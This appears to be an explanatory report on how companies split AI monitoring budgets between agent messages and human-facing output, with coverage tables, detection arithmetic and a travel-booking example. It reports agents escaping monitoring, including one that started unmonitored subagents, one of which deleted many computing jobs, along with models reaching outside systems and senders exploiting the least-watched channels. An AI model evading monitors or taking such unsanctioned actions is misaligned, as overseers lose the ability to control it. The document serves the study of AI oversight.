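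Anthropic also used layers in a search for incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. A simple scan first checked about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. Anthropic says this search found the four known incidents again. An earlier search had covered fewer transcripts and missed one of the four, so the first layer needs broad coverage, even if its checks are superficial.

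*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, lists how much of its internal traffic the offline monitors read:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other long reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a real impact, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
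| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The division of the monitoring budget depends mostly on an action's consequences rather than on who receives a message, since tool calls with a real impact get 125 times the coverage of other tool use. The monitors that see only outputs can't compare a message with the request that prompted it.

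The low rates can miss a lot. If an incident spans ten transcripts, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them at 25% coverage, but only a 2% chance at 0.2%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The commentary also describes an agent that started several subagents outside any monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

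### What gets through the layers

A person can act on a harmful message only if every layer of monitoring catches it. Suppose the monitor reads 25% of a stream and flags 90% of the harmful messages it reads. A filter then keeps half of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful messages they see. The system catches 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 9%, of the harmful messages. Improving the monitor from 90% to 99% would raise this only to 9.9%, whereas doubling the coverage would raise it to 18%. A company therefore needs to know all four numbers to decide where to spend more money.

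Outsiders can't work out these numbers for the leading companies. GovAI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor in each kind of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and the time until detection. It adds that the results are meaningful only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

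The people who review what the monitors flag also need testing, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of them. Airports have tested their luggage screeners for years by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue, which can also keep reviewers alert. Dana's employer could add a hotel instruction without "refundable" to the queue once a week and see who notices. Reviewers may look harder when they suspect a test, so the results will probably overstate how many errors they usually catch.

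Speed matters as well as recall. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also note that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people.

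Reviewers also do better with fewer, well-chosen cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which sending people only selected cases raised recall by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything, at a 1% false alarm rate. It recommends using reviewers where they can still change the outcome, so an alert should pause the action it concerns.

### Which messages come first

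The harm a message can do depends largely on what its recipient can do. A flight subagent that can only search will at worst recommend the wrong fare, but a hotel subagent with the company's credit card can lose money in seconds. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that the more computing power and access an agent doing AI research can use without approval, the more likely and severe a loss of control becomes. Permissions are also a practical basis for priorities because the company sets them and a sender can't change them by wording a message innocently.

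The next factor is whether an action can be undone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for actions that are irreversible, external, unfamiliar or high-impact. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Notes by jc-aiwiki on an Anthropic study put them at 0.8% of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public service, and give emailing a customer as an example. If that share held, a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day would have 80,000 irreversible ones to check. At Gemini 4's price in the network security study, checking those would cost $720 a day, compared with $90,000 for checking every action.

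Messages that leave the company also need priority, because it can't take them back. Applied to Dana's trip, these criteria give the following priorities:

| Text | What could follow | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight subagent's search report | A poor recommendation | Random sample |
| Instruction to the hotel subagent | Payment for the wrong room | Comparison with Dana's request, before payment |
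| Booking message to the hotel chain | The chain keeps her passport number | Fixed form and filter, before sending |
| Note in the shared trip file | Errors in later bookings | Cheap check on every entry, closer reading of a sample |
| Confirmation to Dana | She relies on wrong terms | Comparison with the booking, soon after sending |

Two of the agent messages get a stricter check than the confirmation does, and the search report gets a lighter one. If Dana had asked about medicine instead of a hotel, the answer she reads would get the strictest check, because she could act on it before anyone corrected it.

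Avenhaus gives another reason to allocate monitoring by a message's consequences when the sender may be acting deliberately. In arms control, inspectors have to put more effort where violations are more profitable, and violations are also concentrated there. An agent that wants to misuse money will likewise target the messages that lead to payments.

### Dividing by audience alone

A rule based only on audience treats all agent messages alike, whether they concern a seat preference or a payment. The budget model shows how much additional harm this can let through. Suppose that in each stream, 10% of the messages cause 80% of the harm, and that the company can identify this group in advance from permissions and reversibility. Searching a group uses budget in proportion to the number of messages in it. The other inputs come from the first row of the earlier example, with a budget of 40.

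| Division of the budget | Undetected harm |
|---|---|
| Everything on human-facing output | 101.3 |
| Everything on agent messages | 83.5 |
| Half on each | 46.3 |
| Best split by audience | 44.2 |
| Best split by consequence, ignoring audience | 14.2 |
| Best split by both | 14.1 |

Leaving either human-facing output or agent messages unmonitored is a serious mistake. Once both get a reasonable share of the budget, adjusting the split reduces harm very little, while choosing the right messages to monitor within each stream removes about two-thirds of the remaining harm. The best plan spends about a third of the budget on the most consequential tenth of the messages. It keeps the same split as before, with 15.6 for human-facing output and 24.4 for agent messages.

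The size of this gain depends on assuming that harm is so concentrated. If the most consequential tenth caused half of the harm instead of 80%, the best plan would leave 30.6 undetected. If the company couldn't tell in advance which messages were consequential, there would be no gain. A sender deliberately causing harm would also try to use whichever group the company watches least, which is another reason to keep some random checks there.

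Audience alone doesn't predict where the gaps in monitoring are either. One of the largest known gaps was in chats between people and models. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content in about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The same setting switched off the record of flags, so no reviewer could have noticed the problem from the log, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from the company's own teams, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse.

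A message's audience is still useful for estimating some of the inputs, though it can't replace the others. It affects how much harm someone would catch without monitoring, and some kinds of harm, such as flattery, occur mainly when a person is reading.

### Numbers that companies still need

Nobody has good measurements of most of the quantities in the budget model.

| Quantity | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
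|---|---|---|
| Number of agent messages | Output tokens from agent tools | A separate count of messages |
| Chance of harm | Laboratory tasks, such as those in AgentLeak | Rates in ordinary use |
| Size of harm | Individual incidents | Typical losses, including rare large ones |
| Share people catch | Experiments with planted errors | Results for people with time to check and something at stake |
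| Share later checks catch | Studies of particular agent teams | Rates for common business systems |
| Cost of finding harm (*c*) | Recall at one or two settings | Recall at several levels of spending |
| Recall of the whole system | Tests of the monitors | Tests that include filters and reviewers |
| Senders that switch channels | OpenAI's message board | How often agents do this on purpose |

The size of the harm may be the hardest to estimate, because a company may never have seen the rare cases that do the most damage. Measurements also go out of date quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this can happen to outside assessments because companies keep changing their monitoring as they change how they use agents.

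A company can measure *c* for its own systems by planting errors. Suppose Dana's employer spends $10,000 a month on monitoring agent messages, and its monitors and reviewers find 39% of the planted errors. Then e^(−10/*c*) is 0.61, so *c* is about 20. By the formula, doubling the spending should raise the share found to 63%. If the share rises to only 45%, the extra money is achieving less than expected, and the company should try spending it on the other stream or on a different kind of check.
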